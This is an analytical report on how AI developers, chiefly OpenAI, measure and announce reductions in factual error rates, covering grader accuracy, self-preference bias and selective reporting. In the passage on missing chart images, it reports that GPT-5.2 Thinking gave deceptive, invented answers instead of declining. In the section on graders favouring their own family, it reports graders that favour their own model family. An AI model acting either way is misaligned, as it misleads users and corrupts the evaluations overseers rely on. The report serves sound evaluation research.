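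The 75% agreement between OpenAI's grader and its human raters for GPT-5 is hard to interpret. If OpenAI had drawn the checked claims at random from GPT-4o's and gpt-5-main's answers, the grader would have marked only about a tenth of them false. To disagree with the grader on 25% of the claims, the humans would have had to mark many claims false that it had accepted. But OpenAI found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the humans did. The sample therefore probably contained an unusually high share of claims the grader had marked false. If so, the 75% describes agreement on difficult cases, and the grader's accuracy across all claims could be much higher.

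Amatya and colleagues published a more informative audit, in which two of them independently labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's labels. They agreed with each other on 78% of the claims, and VeriScore's labels matched their consensus on 84%. Among claims on which both people agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so about a third of the "errors" it found were not errors according to the two auditors.

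Niwa and colleagues tested graders on claims from real model answers to questions based on misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. Three professional annotators checked each claim. Given text from the relevant web page, GPT-5.1 labelled 74.1% of claims correctly and Sonnet 5 labelled 74.6%. The test was hard because the graders had to choose between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", and newer models would probably do better. Both models were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question. Sonnet 5 labelled 67% of these correctly, compared with 77% of supplementary claims. A grader's overall accuracy can therefore overstate its accuracy on the claims that matter most to the user.

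Stronger models also disagree with one another. *Beyond Benchmarks*, from the fact-checking platform Lenz, had five leading models with web search rate 997 user-submitted claims on a five-point scale. All five chose the same verdict for only 37% of the claims. Part of the disagreement was between adjacent verdicts, such as "true" and "mostly true", but on 23% of claims at least two models were two or more steps apart, as with "true" and "mixed". Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled 23% of the claims "false", compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The measured error rate for the same set of answers can therefore differ substantially depending on which model grades them.

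The people who check the graders also disagree. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2's labels matched one annotator's on 82% of claims and another's, on a different sample, on 94%. The model applied a stricter standard for overstatement than the first annotator, who accepted some borderline claims. A developer that reports "94% agreement with humans" should also report how often the humans agreed with each other.

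### Graders that favour their own family

Language models tend to rate their own answers too highly. This is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may deserve high ratings. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) deals with this by comparing a model's scores for its own answers with a separate set of trusted judgments. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses statistical controls for quality instead. It found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still gave their own answers higher scores, and that GPT and Claude graders also tended to favour other models from the same company. But two weaker Claude models showed almost no preference for their own answers, and Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, rated its own too low.

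In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that ranked medical answers placed its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of this bias, so the graders seem to respond to something in the answers themselves, such as their style.

When OpenAI compares two of its own models, this bias may partly cancel out because the grader may be lenient towards both. But if the grader comes from the same generation as the new model, it may be more lenient towards that model. The August card does not name the grading model, so outsiders can't tell which generation it comes from. The bias is a greater concern when a developer uses its own grader to compare its model with a competitor's.

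These studies also measured ratings and rankings, which depend more on taste than a factual check does, such as whether Kilimanjaro is in Kenya. For fact-checking, shared mistakes may be a bigger problem than favouritism. A grader that learned a misconception from the same training data as the tested model may accept it without searching carefully. That would lower the measured error rates of both models and hide the mistakes they share.

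### How grader errors change the result

Two numbers describe a grader's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of false claims that it marks as false, and specificity is the share of true claims that it marks as true. The error rate that the developer observes is then:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The first part counts the false claims the grader catches, and the second counts the true claims it wrongly marks as false. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives an equivalent formula.

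Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, and the old model makes 10,000 claims, of which 2% are false. The grader catches 160 of the 200 false claims and wrongly marks 196 of the 9,800 true ones as false. It therefore reports 356 errors, or 3.6%, and more than half are false alarms. If only 1% of the new model's 10,000 claims are false, the grader catches 80 of 100 and wrongly marks 198 of 9,900, which gives 278 errors, or 2.8%. The observed error rate therefore falls by only 22% when the true rate halves.

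The false alarms cause this, not the missed errors. Without false alarms, the grader would report 160 errors and then 80, which is the correct 50% reduction even though it missed a fifth of the false claims both times. The number of false alarms hardly changes when a model improves, because they come from true claims, and nearly all of both models' claims are true.

The result becomes much less reliable if the grader's accuracy differs between the models. Newer models may write in a style that is easier to check, for example by giving full names and exact dates. They may also make more obscure claims, for which the grader struggles to find evidence. The table keeps sensitivity at 80% and varies the other figures:

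| Case | True rate, old → new | Specificity, old → new | Observed rate, old → new | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy on both models | 2% → 1% | 98% → 98% | 3.6% → 2.8% | 22% fall |
| New answers easier to check | 2% → 2% | 98% → 99% | 3.6% → 2.6% | 28% fall |
| New answers harder to check | 2% → 1% | 98% → 97% | 3.6% → 3.8% | 6% rise |
| Equal accuracy, harder prompts | 20% → 10% | 98% → 98% | 17.6% → 9.8% | 44% fall |

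A model that has not improved can thus appear to make 28% fewer errors, and a model that makes half as many errors can appear slightly worse. Hard prompts reduce this problem because they produce more real errors for each false alarm, which is an advantage of using flagged conversations.

The response-level error rate is even more vulnerable, because one false alarm is enough to count a whole answer as containing an error. Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, all true, and the grader's mistakes are independent of each other. With a specificity of 98%, the grader has a 33% chance of wrongly marking at least one claim. With 99%, the chance is 18%. If the grader's specificity differed by that much between two models that never made an error, one could appear to have a 45% lower error rate than the other.

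It is unclear how accurate OpenAI's grader is on this scale, but the VeriScore audit gives a rough idea of what is plausible. Suppose a grader rejected 100 of 1,000 claims and was right as often as VeriScore was. Then 65 of the rejected claims and 27 of the 900 accepted ones would be false. That gives a sensitivity of about 71% and a specificity of about 96%, which is worse than in the example above. But these percentages would change with a different mix of true and false claims, and VeriScore may well be a weaker grader than OpenAI's.

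Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's grader raises few false alarms. With browsing on, OpenAI reported error rates below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking in five subject areas, including law and finance. If nearly all of the model's claims were true, the grader's specificity must have been about 99% or higher, because otherwise false alarms alone would have pushed the rate above 1%. Specificity may be lower on flagged conversations, where the facts are probably harder to check. A low error rate is also weak evidence of high sensitivity, since a grader that missed most false claims would report few errors too.

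### Auditing and correcting the grader

The most direct remedy is to have people check a random sample of the grader's decisions. The sample should include claims from both models, with some that the grader marked true and some that it marked false. The reviewers should not see the grader's label or the model's name. Where possible, they should check individual claims instead of full answers, because the style of a full answer may reveal which model wrote it.

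Many informal checks don't meet this standard. OpenAI inspected GPT-5's claims where its raters and its grader disagreed, but this check can't find claims that both got wrong. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI examined failures in two tests of unsafe content and traced some to faults in the graders. Reviewing failures finds false alarms but not errors that a grader missed.

A large developer can afford a proper audit. Niwa and colleagues paid three professional annotators a total of about $7.50 per claim, so auditing 1,000 claims from each of two models would cost around $15,000. Medical or legal claims would cost more because they need specialists. But specialists also make mistakes. *DeepFact* (2026) hid claims with known answers among those that PhD-level experts were checking, and concluded that the experts' verdicts were unreliable. Developers can use the same technique to measure how accurate their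 auditors are. Otherwise, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out, human errors carry over into the estimate of the grader's accuracy.

Using several graders also helps. Suppose three graders each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, and the developer counts a claim as false only if at least two of them mark it false. If their mistakes were independent, the panel would catch about 90% of false claims and wrongly mark only about 0.1% of true ones. A true fall from 2% to 1% would then appear as a 47% reduction, instead of the 22% that one such grader would show. Real graders would do less well, because they search the same web and make some of the same mistakes. Choosing models from different companies should reduce the overlap. The developer should also publish each grader's result, so that readers can see if one finds a 40% reduction and another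 finds 15%.

A developer can also correct the observed rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people and the grader label the same sample of answers, and using it to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity. Rearranging the formula then gives:

true rate = (observed rate − (1 − specificity)) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the example's figures, the corrected rates are 2% and 1%, again a 50% reduction. But when errors are rare, the correction needs very precise estimates. If the developer estimated specificity at 98.5% instead of the true 98%, the corrected rates would be 2.6% and 1.6%, a reduction of only 38%. To estimate specificity to within half a percentage point, the developer would need people to label about 3,000 true claims, which would cost roughly $22,500.

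According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), a labeled sample from one model can be reused for later models only if the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. They change in the case where the new answers were easier to check, so reusing the old sample would make the false improvement look even larger, with the corrected rate falling from 2% to about 0.7%.

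The safer method is to hand-label a sample of each model's answers and correct each model's error rate separately. Suppose the grader marks 2.6% of all the new model's claims as false. In the hand-labelled sample, it marks 2.5% as false, but people find that only 1.9% are. The developer would subtract the 0.6-point difference and report 2.0%. People must label new answers at every release, but this method can detect a grader that suits the new model's style.

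## What developers have reported, release by release

Between August 2025 and September 2026, OpenAI moved from testing factuality on ordinary ChatGPT prompts to difficult ones, including flagged conversations. The table lists its main results. Arrows point from the old model's error rate to the new model's. "Fewer" and "lower" refer to relative reductions, and quoted words are OpenAI's.

Some rates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 come from charts in the GPT-5.2 system card, as transcribed by the AI news site Aigazine and the marketing blog Elite Content Marketer. Their response-level rates for GPT-5.1 match those in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025).

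| Release | Test set | Old model | Web search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (gpt-5-main), August 2025 | Representative prompts | GPT-4o | On | False claims: 12.9% → 9.6%. Responses with a major error: 20.6% → 11.6% |
| GPT-5 (gpt-5-thinking), August 2025 | Representative prompts | o3 | On | False claims: 12.7% → 4.5%. Responses with a major error: 22.0% → 4.8% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, results published December 2025 | Representative prompts | GPT-5 Thinking | On | False claims: 1.1% → 1.5%. Responses with a major error: 7.3% → 8.8% |
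| | | | Off | Responses with an error: 16.8% → 12.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, December 2025 | Representative prompts | GPT-5.1 Thinking | On | False claims: 1.5% → 0.8%. Responses with an error: 8.8% → 5.8% (card) or 6.1% (announcement) |
| | | | Off | Responses with an error: 12.7% → 10.9% (card) or 12.0% (announcement) |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, 2026 | Flagged | Predecessor | Both | Errors: 22.5% fewer with search, 9.6% fewer without |
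| GPT-5.4, 2026 | Flagged | GPT-5.2 | Not stated | False claims: 33% lower rate. Responses with an error: 18% lower rate |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | High-stakes | GPT-5.3 Instant | Not stated | False claims: 52.5% fewer |
| | Flagged | GPT-5.3 Instant | Not stated | False claims: 37.3% fewer |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Flagged | GPT-5.5 | Not stated | "Slightly fewer" errors. Repeats the flagged error "significantly less often" |
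| GPT-5.6 Luna, August 2026 | High-stakes | GPT-5.5 Instant | Not stated | Responses with an error: 62% fewer |
| | Factuality-heavy and flagged | GPT-5.5 Instant | Not stated | Error rates roughly 30% lower |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | High-stakes | GPT-5.5 Instant | Not stated | Responses with an error: 68% fewer |
| | All three sets | GPT-5.5 Instant | Not stated | Error rates roughly 60% lower |
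| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Flagged | GPT-5.6 Sol | Not stated | "Substantially fewer" errors. "Significantly less likely" to repeat the flagged error |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, September 2026 | Flagged | GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | Not stated | "Substantially fewer" errors. "Less likely" to repeat the flagged error |

OpenAI's text does not give the number of test conversations or a margin of error for any of these results.

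### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2

OpenAI's chart for GPT-5 also shows how many correct claims each model made per response, so readers can check whether the new models made fewer errors just by writing less. GPT-4o averaged 6.8 correct claims and gpt-5-main 5.9. Given the error rates, GPT-4o made about 1.0 false claims per response and gpt-5-main about 0.63, a fall of 38%. The claim-level error rate fell by less, 26%, because gpt-5-main also made fewer claims overall. Length had less effect for gpt-5-thinking, which made nearly as many correct claims as o3 (7.2 against 7.7). Compared with o3, its false claims per response fell by about 70%, close to the 65% fall in its error rate.

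The choice of test made a much bigger difference. On long answers to questions from public tests, OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking made over 80% fewer factual errors than o3. On SimpleQA without web access, gpt-5-thinking gave wrong answers to 40% of questions, compared with 46% for o3. That is a reduction of 13%, and the share of right answers was only one percentage point higher. OpenAI had focused on open-ended questions when it trained the model, which probably explains why answers to short questions improved so little.

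GPT-5.1 Thinking seems to have been less accurate than GPT-5 Thinking when it could search the web. Its claim-level error rate was about a third higher, and its response-level rate about a fifth higher. Without search, it made errors in 24% fewer responses. Perhaps GPT-5.1 handled search results less carefully but recalled facts more accurately. The rise in errors with search could also be chance. Aigazine reported that the test used thousands of prompts, but OpenAI gives no number in the card. With 1,000 prompts, a rise from 7.3% to 8.8% would not be surprising even if the two models were equally accurate.

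The test evidently changed between August and December 2025. GPT-5 Thinking appears in the charts for both months, but its claim-level error rate fell from 4.5% to 1.1% while its response-level rate rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. A model update is unlikely to have caused both changes. More likely, OpenAI changed the prompts, the grader or the way it counts claims. The difference between o3's 12.7% in August and GPT-5.2's 0.8% in December therefore doesn't show that false claims fell by 94%.

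OpenAI published two sets of results for GPT-5.2 on the same day. In the announcement, GPT-5.2 made errors in 6.1% of responses with search and 12.0% without. In the card's charts, the figures are 5.8% and 10.9%. GPT-5.1's rates are the same in both places, so OpenAI probably reused its GPT-5.1 results and tested GPT-5.2 twice, perhaps with different versions or settings. Without search, the two GPT-5.2 figures differ by only about a point, but in relative terms the reduction from GPT-5.1 is 6% in the announcement and 14% in the card.

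OpenAI ran both models at their highest available reasoning effort, which was high for GPT-5.1 and a new setting, xhigh, for GPT-5.2. Some of GPT-5.2's improvement may therefore come from the extra reasoning.

Comparing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.1 rather than GPT-5 also made the reduction larger. With search, the announcement's response-level error rate for GPT-5.2 is 30% lower than GPT-5.1's but only about 16% lower than GPT-5's. In the card, OpenAI more modestly described GPT-5.2's performance relative to its predecessors as "on par with (or slightly better)". Both descriptions are defensible for a fall of about three percentage points.

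### Flagged and high-stakes prompts

GPT-5.2's error rates are the most recent in the table to come from representative prompts, so they are the table's latest indication of how often errors occur in ordinary use. When the model could search, roughly 6% of its responses to these prompts contained an error.

With GPT-5.3 Instant, the reduction on flagged conversations was more than twice as large with search as without it. GPT-5.2 had shown a similar difference on representative prompts. OpenAI's newer models thus seem to have improved more at finding and using sources than at recalling facts. In August, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) also attributed that model's greater accuracy to better use of the sources it finds. The missing search settings for GPT-5.4 and later models are therefore a serious omission, because someone who builds a product on one of these models without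 web search can't tell whether to expect the published reduction or a much smaller one.

OpenAI gave both the claim-level and the response-level reduction for GPT-5.4, but its announcement of GPT-5.5 Instant gave only the claim-level reduction. OpenAI advertised the new model's answers as tighter, so it may have made fewer errors because it wrote less. On health questions, however, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August models, shows that it wrote more, averaging 1,922 characters on HealthBench compared with 1,724 for GPT-5.3 Instant.

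In July 2026, OpenAI published two results for GPT-5.6 Sol on flagged conversations that point to very different amounts of progress. Sol made "slightly fewer" factual errors than GPT-5.5 but repeated the errors that users had flagged "significantly less often". Suppose that in 100 flagged conversations, GPT-5.5 made an error in 60 and repeated the flagged error in 30 of those. A new model that made an error in 57 and repeated the flagged one in 15 would fit this description:

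| | Old model | New model | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that repeat the flagged error | 30 | 15 | 50% fall |
| Answers with only other errors | 30 | 42 | 40% rise |
| Answers with any error | 60 | 57 | 5% fall |

The new model avoids half of the old mistakes, yet a user in one of these conversations would still get a wrong statement almost as often as before. One possible innocent reason is that many flagged errors came from gaps in older models' knowledge that more recent training data has filled. But the response-level error rate better indicates whether answers have become more reliable, and in July it had barely changed.

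Four weeks later, in August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates on flagged conversations were roughly 60% lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant, the everyday ChatGPT model that OpenAI was about to replace. In July, it had compared Sol with GPT-5.5. OpenAI had also changed Sol since then, partly to make it "more reliable with facts" in ordinary chats. To separate the effect of those changes from the effect of using a different comparison model, OpenAI would have to test the July and August versions of Sol against the same model.

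The August figure compares the model paying users were about to get with the one they had, which is the comparison most of them would have wanted. The July figure is more relevant to a developer deciding whether to move from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6.

In September, OpenAI reported factuality results for GPT-6 Astra only on flagged conversations, and did the same for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, so outsiders can't check whether these models improved as much on other prompts.

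Shorter answers may explain some of the improvement in GPT-6 Sol and Luna. On HealthBench, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Sol's answers were about 45% shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and GPT-6 Luna's about 35% shorter than GPT-5.6 Luna's. Suppose that 2% of a model's claims are false and that its errors are independent. If the model goes from making 20 claims per response to making 11, the share of responses containing an error falls from 33% to 20%, a 40% reduction, even though 2% of its claims are still false.

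Astra's answers on HealthBench were about as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's (1,760 characters against 1,764), so its "substantially fewer" errors are better evidence of a real gain in accuracy. This assumes that answer lengths on HealthBench resemble those in flagged conversations, which may not be true. OpenAI adjusts its HealthBench scores for length because longer answers have more chances to earn points. Shorter answers have the advantage in a factuality test, but OpenAI mentions no adjustment for that.

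### Which figures reach the announcements

People who read only the announcement see only the results OpenAI chose to include. This mattered most for GPT-5.6 Luna, which became the default model for users on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans in August 2026. The only factuality figure OpenAI gave for Luna in the announcement was that its responses to financial, medical and legal prompts were 62% less likely to contain an error than GPT-5.5 Instant's. In the system card, OpenAI reported a reduction of over 60% on those prompts, but roughly 30% on both the factuality-heavy prompts and the flagged conversations.

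For every 100 errors the old model made on the high-stakes prompts, Luna would make about 38, compared with about 70 on either of the other sets. OpenAI calls the factuality-heavy prompts its "primary prompt set", so the announcement left out the main result as well as the one from flagged conversations. Someone on the free plan who mostly asks about history or football has more reason to expect a 30% reduction in errors than a 62% one.

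Even the 30% may overstate Luna's improvement. OpenAI calls Sol's gains statistically significant but does not say the same of Luna's. Luna's answers on HealthBench were 18% shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's. If its answers in the factuality tests were shorter by as much, that alone could lower the share of responses containing an error by up to 18%. OpenAI does not specify whether the 30% refers to claims or responses.

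The omission made little difference for Sol. OpenAI announced a 68% reduction on high-stakes prompts, and the card gives roughly 60% for all three sets.

OpenAI's May announcement of GPT-5.5 Instant similarly includes the high-stakes and flagged results but no figure for the factuality-heavy prompts. OpenAI did write that the largest gains were in "domains where accuracy matters most", which implies smaller gains elsewhere. The May announcement counts false claims, while the August one counts responses with errors, so comparing 52.5% with 62% or 68% doesn't show whether progress on high-stakes prompts sped up.

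The launch figure for GPT-5 was again the larger of two. According to Chatbase, a company that sells AI agents, OpenAI said at launch that GPT-5's responses were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. That corresponds to the system card's 44% response-level reduction for gpt-5-main. The card also gives a claim-level reduction, which is 26%. Its response-level rate counts only major errors, which Chatbase doesn't mention.

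OpenAI doesn't always announce the largest number, though. For GPT-5.2 it announced a 30% reduction in responses with errors, although the claim-level error rates in the card's chart fell by 47%. It also included the much smaller improvement without search in an appendix to the same announcement. For GPT-5.3 Instant it published the 9.6% alongside the 22.5%, and for GPT-5.4 the 18% alongside the 33%. OpenAI seems to choose its figures inconsistently rather than always picking the most flattering one. But readers still can't tell from the announcement alone whether a figure is typical of the results or the best of them.

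Developers are less likely to announce setbacks than improvements. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts, GPT-5.2 Thinking gave a deceptive response 54% of the time, compared with 34% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. When the prompt also imposed a strict format, such as "Only output an integer", the figures were 89% and 34%. OpenAI explained that GPT-5.2 prioritized following the format over declining to answer. A user who forgot to attach a chart could have received an invented number, though this differs from an ordinary factual error. OpenAI reported the problem in the system card but not in the announcement, which has sections on factuality and chart reading.

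The precise hallucination rates in the GPT-6 Astra announcement probably concern the models' descriptions of their own capabilities. For flagged conversations, the text of the system card gives no number, only the phrase "substantially fewer". A reader looking for a factual error rate could easily mistake the announcement's figures for one.

### What OpenAI leaves out

The most useful missing figure is the number of test conversations. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep the conversations private, but publishing how many there are would reveal nothing about any user. It already gives such details for other tests. In the GPT-6 card, OpenAI reports that in 50,319 simulated coding tasks it found 42 cases of GPT-6 Sol behaving in ways that a user would strongly object to, and 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol. With those counts, anyone can calculate the 36% reduction and judge how much of it might be chance.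 The same card has 95% confidence intervals for tests of how well the models resist attempts to bypass their safeguards.

OpenAI has also become less clear about how serious an error must be to count. For GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, it defined the response-level error rate as the share of responses with at least one major factual error. By August 2026, it was describing the rate as the share with any factual error. If minor errors now count, a model could improve its score by getting more middle initials right while giving as many wrong drug doses as before. Reporting major and minor errors separately would show which kind had changed, and the GPT-5 grader already distinguished between them.

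OpenAI was also inconsistent about the reproduction rate, which it reported on in July and September but not in August, when it described only the claim-level and response-level rates. August had the large improvement, with roughly 60% lower error rates for Sol, and it would have been helpful to know how much of that came from avoiding errors users had already flagged.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI uses the same flagged set for each release. Its descriptions of the set in July, August and September 2026 are nearly identical, but they include no version number or date. If GPT-5.5 Instant makes 37.3% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant, and GPT-5.6 Sol's error rate is 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's, then Sol would appear to make about 75% fewer errors than GPT-5.3 Instant. That figure is valid only if both comparisons used the same conversations, grader and metric, and OpenAI has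 confirmed none of these.

### Other developers

Anthropic, xAI and Google also publish factuality results, but only OpenAI appears to report results from errors that users flagged. The others may well run such tests without publishing them.

Anthropic's tests put more emphasis on honesty. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, one test for Claude Mythos Preview used questions with false premises, such as one that assumed Kilimanjaro is in Kenya and asked which Kenyan town is closest to its summit. Mythos Preview rejected the premise 80% of the time, compared with 76% for Claude Opus 4.6. Its failure rate was therefore 17% lower (20% versus 24%). Anthropic had made the test harder, so these scores are not comparable with those in its earlier cards.

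Another test, MASK, measures whether pressure can make a model say something it believes is false. Opus 4.6 was honest in 90.3% of cases and Mythos Preview in 95.4%, so the rate of dishonest answers fell by about half. But MASK does not measure factual errors, since a model that wrongly believes Kilimanjaro is in Kenya would pass by saying so.

Anthropic also tests for what it calls input hallucinations, in which a model misdescribes the material it was given, for example by claiming to have a tool that nobody provided or by inventing the contents of a missing file. This is similar to OpenAI's test with missing images. Anthropic reports using two sets of 500 prompts.

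xAI, which makes the Grok models, has published error rates on production queries. That is closer to the representative prompts that OpenAI used for GPT-5 than to a flagged-error test set. Google's SimpleQA Verified, on which Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview, consists of short questions, not users' conversations.

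## What a relative reduction in errors does and does not show

A drop from 60% to 30% in the share of a model's answers that contain a factual error halves its response-level error rate, and so does a drop from 1% to 0.5%. The first removes 30 faulty answers per 100, and the second removes 0.5 per 100.

This difference matters to someone deciding whether to check an answer. Suppose a check takes five minutes and always finds the error. It is worth doing if the chance of an error, multiplied by the time the error would cost, comes to more than five minutes:

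| Answers with an error | Check if an error would cost more than |
|---|---|
| 60% | 8 minutes |
| 30% | 17 minutes |
| 1% | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| 0.5% | 16 hours 40 minutes |

Halving the error rate doubles how harmful an error must be to justify checking an answer, so it changes the decision only when the harm lies between the old threshold and the new one. A traveller who could miss a flight because of a wrong visa rule should check whether the error rate is 60% or 30%, and someone wondering when a film came out needn't check at either rate.

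A more accurate model can leave a user with more undetected errors if the user checks fewer of its answers. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 answers wrong, and a user checks 80 of them at random and misses about two errors. If the next model gets five wrong and the user, reassured by the announcement, checks only 40, the user misses about three.

A small absolute reduction in the error rate can still prevent many errors when a model has many users. In the GPT-5.5 Instant announcement, OpenAI calls Instant the "daily driver for hundreds of millions of people". If 100 million people each asked one factual question a day, reducing the share of faulty answers from 1% to 0.5% would prevent 500,000 of them daily.

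A larger percentage reduction doesn't always mean more errors disappeared. According to the rates in Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%*, the 47% reduction from GPT-5.1 Thinking to GPT-5.2 Thinking meant seven fewer false claims per thousand. The 26% reduction from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main meant 33 fewer, though OpenAI's test had probably changed between the two comparisons.

### From false claims to faulty answers

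Announcements often give only one of the two error rates, and a simple formula shows how they are related. Suppose an answer contains k claims, and each is false with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that a given claim is true is 1 − q, so the chance that all k are true is (1 − q)^k. The answer contains at least one error in every other case:

response-level error rate = 1 − (1 − q)^k

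For answers with 20 claims, halving the claim-level rate has these effects:

| Claim-level rate | Response-level rate | Fall in response-level rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% → 10% | 98.8% → 87.8% | 11% |
| 5% → 2.5% | 64.2% → 39.7% | 38% |
| 0.5% → 0.25% | 9.5% → 4.9% | 49% |

When errors are common, most faulty answers contain several, so removing half of the errors usually leaves an answer with at least one. A faulty answer usually contains just one error when errors are rare, and removing it makes the whole answer correct.

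OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but its responses were only 18% less likely to contain an error. The two figures can differ this much because a response contains many claims, and one false claim is enough to count as an error. For example, if each response makes 20 claims and errors are independent, cutting the share of false claims by 33%, from 8% to about 5.4%, lowers the share of responses with an error from 81.1% to 66.8%, a reduction of about 18%.

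The share of answers containing an error also falls by 18% if the share of false claims drops from 16% to 10.7% with 10 claims per answer, or from 4% to 2.7% with 40. A reader therefore can't tell from the two percentages how often GPT-5.2's claims were false. In all three cases, about 80% of the older model's answers contain an error, but inferring that figure requires assuming that both models write answers of the same length and that errors are independent.

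Errors are often not independent. A model that places Kilimanjaro in Kenya may then recommend a Kenyan visa, Kenyan currency and a Kenyan park office, all because of the first error. Other answers contain no errors because the model knows the subject well. A given number of false claims therefore affects fewer answers than the formula predicts.

For example, suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with 20 claims each, and 8% of the claims are false. If the 1,600 false claims are independent, about 811 answers contain at least one. If they cluster eight to an answer, only 200 answers do. Now suppose the next model makes 1,072 false claims, which is 33% fewer. The share of answers with a false claim could fall from 81% to 67% if the errors are independent, or from 20% to 16.4% if they are clustered in 164 answers. Both are relative reductions of about 18%.

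OpenAI's chart for GPT-5 gives a rough idea of how far off the formula can be. GPT-4o made about 7.8 claims per response, and 12.9% of its claims were false. If errors were independent and every response had the average number of claims, 66% of responses would contain at least one false claim. The chart shows errors in 20.6% of responses, but it counts only major errors. The gap may be partly due to errors clustering in the same responses, and the rest may be due to the chart leaving out minor errors.

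The formula also suggests that response-level results on flagged conversations can understate an improvement. If GPT-5.4's 33% claim-level reduction carried over to ordinary questions on which only 0.5% of claims were false, the response-level rate would fall by 32%, not 18%. It is unclear whether the reduction carries over.

The gap between the two rates was even wider for the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that on flagged conversations GPT-5.5's claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's, while its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI explains that GPT-5.5 tends to make more claims per response.

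The wording of the first figure is ambiguous. OpenAI probably meant that the share of false claims fell by 23%, since it had described GPT-5.4's improvement that way. Read literally, the figure would mean that if 75% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, 92% of GPT-5.5's were, so false claims would have fallen from 25% to 8%, a reduction of 69%.

On the second reading, suppose GPT-5.4 made 20 claims per answer and 5% were false. GPT-5.5's claim-level rate would be 3.85%, and it would need to make about 25 claims per answer for the response-level rate to fall by only 3%. Each answer would then contain about 24 true claims instead of 19, and still about one false claim. This helps someone who wants detail and can tolerate a mistake, but barely helps someone who needs the whole answer to be right. Zvi Mowshowitz, in the blog post *GPT 5.5: The System Card* (2026), cited the extra claims as one reason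 to doubt that the result showed a general improvement.

### Shorter answers and declined questions

A model can halve its errors without any increase in its factual knowledge. The table compares four possible successors to a model that answers 100 questions with 10 claims each, 5% of which are false. Errors are assumed to be independent, and a declined question counts as a response without an error.

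| | True claims | False claims | Claim-level rate | Response-level rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 950 | 50 | 5% | 40% |
| Half as likely to get each claim wrong | 975 | 25 | 2.5% | 22% |
| Writes half as many claims | 475 | 25 | 5% | 23% |
| Declines half of the questions | 475 | 25 | 5% | 20% |
| Adds ten safe facts to every answer | 1,950 | 50 | 2.5% | 40% |

The first three successors all make half as many false claims as the old model, and their response-level rates are nearly the same, but only one of them has become more accurate. The claim-level rate distinguishes that model from the two that only wrote less, but it also halves for the last model, which repeats every mistake the old model made and adds safe facts. Neither rate is enough by itself. The most useful addition is the number of true claims, which halves for the models that wrote less and doubles for the one that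 padded its answers.

It is hard to tell how much answer length contributed to OpenAI's results. DataNorth's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 Instant* reports that the new model's answers use roughly 30% fewer words than GPT-5.3 Instant's. Suppose the number of claims fell by the same proportion. If the announced 37.3% is a drop in the number of false claims, the share of claims that were false fell by only about 10%. If it is a drop in that share, as the system card suggests, the number of false claims per answer fell by 56%.

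Word count is a poor measure of how many factual claims an answer makes. OpenAI writes that the new model can deliver the same information in fewer words, and that it asks fewer follow-up questions and uses fewer gratuitous emojis, which shortens answers without removing facts. Length also depends on the subject, and the new model's answers were longer on HealthBench.

Brevity can also be an improvement. Someone who asks which country Kilimanjaro is in wants one fact, and adding nine more about its glaciers and first ascent gives the model nine more chances to be wrong. When a model omits facts the user doesn't need, the user loses nothing and runs into fewer errors. But a count of factual errors doesn't distinguish this from omitting a warning that a drug interacts with alcohol, which makes the answer more dangerous even if every statement left in it is true.

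One way to separate length from accuracy is to compare models at equal length. OpenAI does something similar for HealthBench, where it ran several models at different verbosity settings, estimated how much the score rises with length, and adjusts scores accordingly. The adjustment can reverse a ranking. In the GPT-5.5 card, GPT-5.1 scores 64.2 and GPT-5 scores 63.1 before the adjustment, but GPT-5.1's answers were 45% longer, and after the adjustment it scores 50.9 and GPT-5 scores 57.7. For factual errors, a developer could ask both models for short, medium and long answers and compare their error rates where the answers contain about the same number of claims.

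**Abstention.** Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong. Its successor declines 50 of them and gets 20 wrong, a halving, but its right answers also fall from 60 to 30. It is still wrong on 40% of the questions it attempts, so it might as well have picked the 50 at random. A model that could recognise its own weak spots would achieve the same halving at no cost:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong as a share of attempts |
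|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40% |
| Declines at random | 30 | 20 | 50 | 40% |
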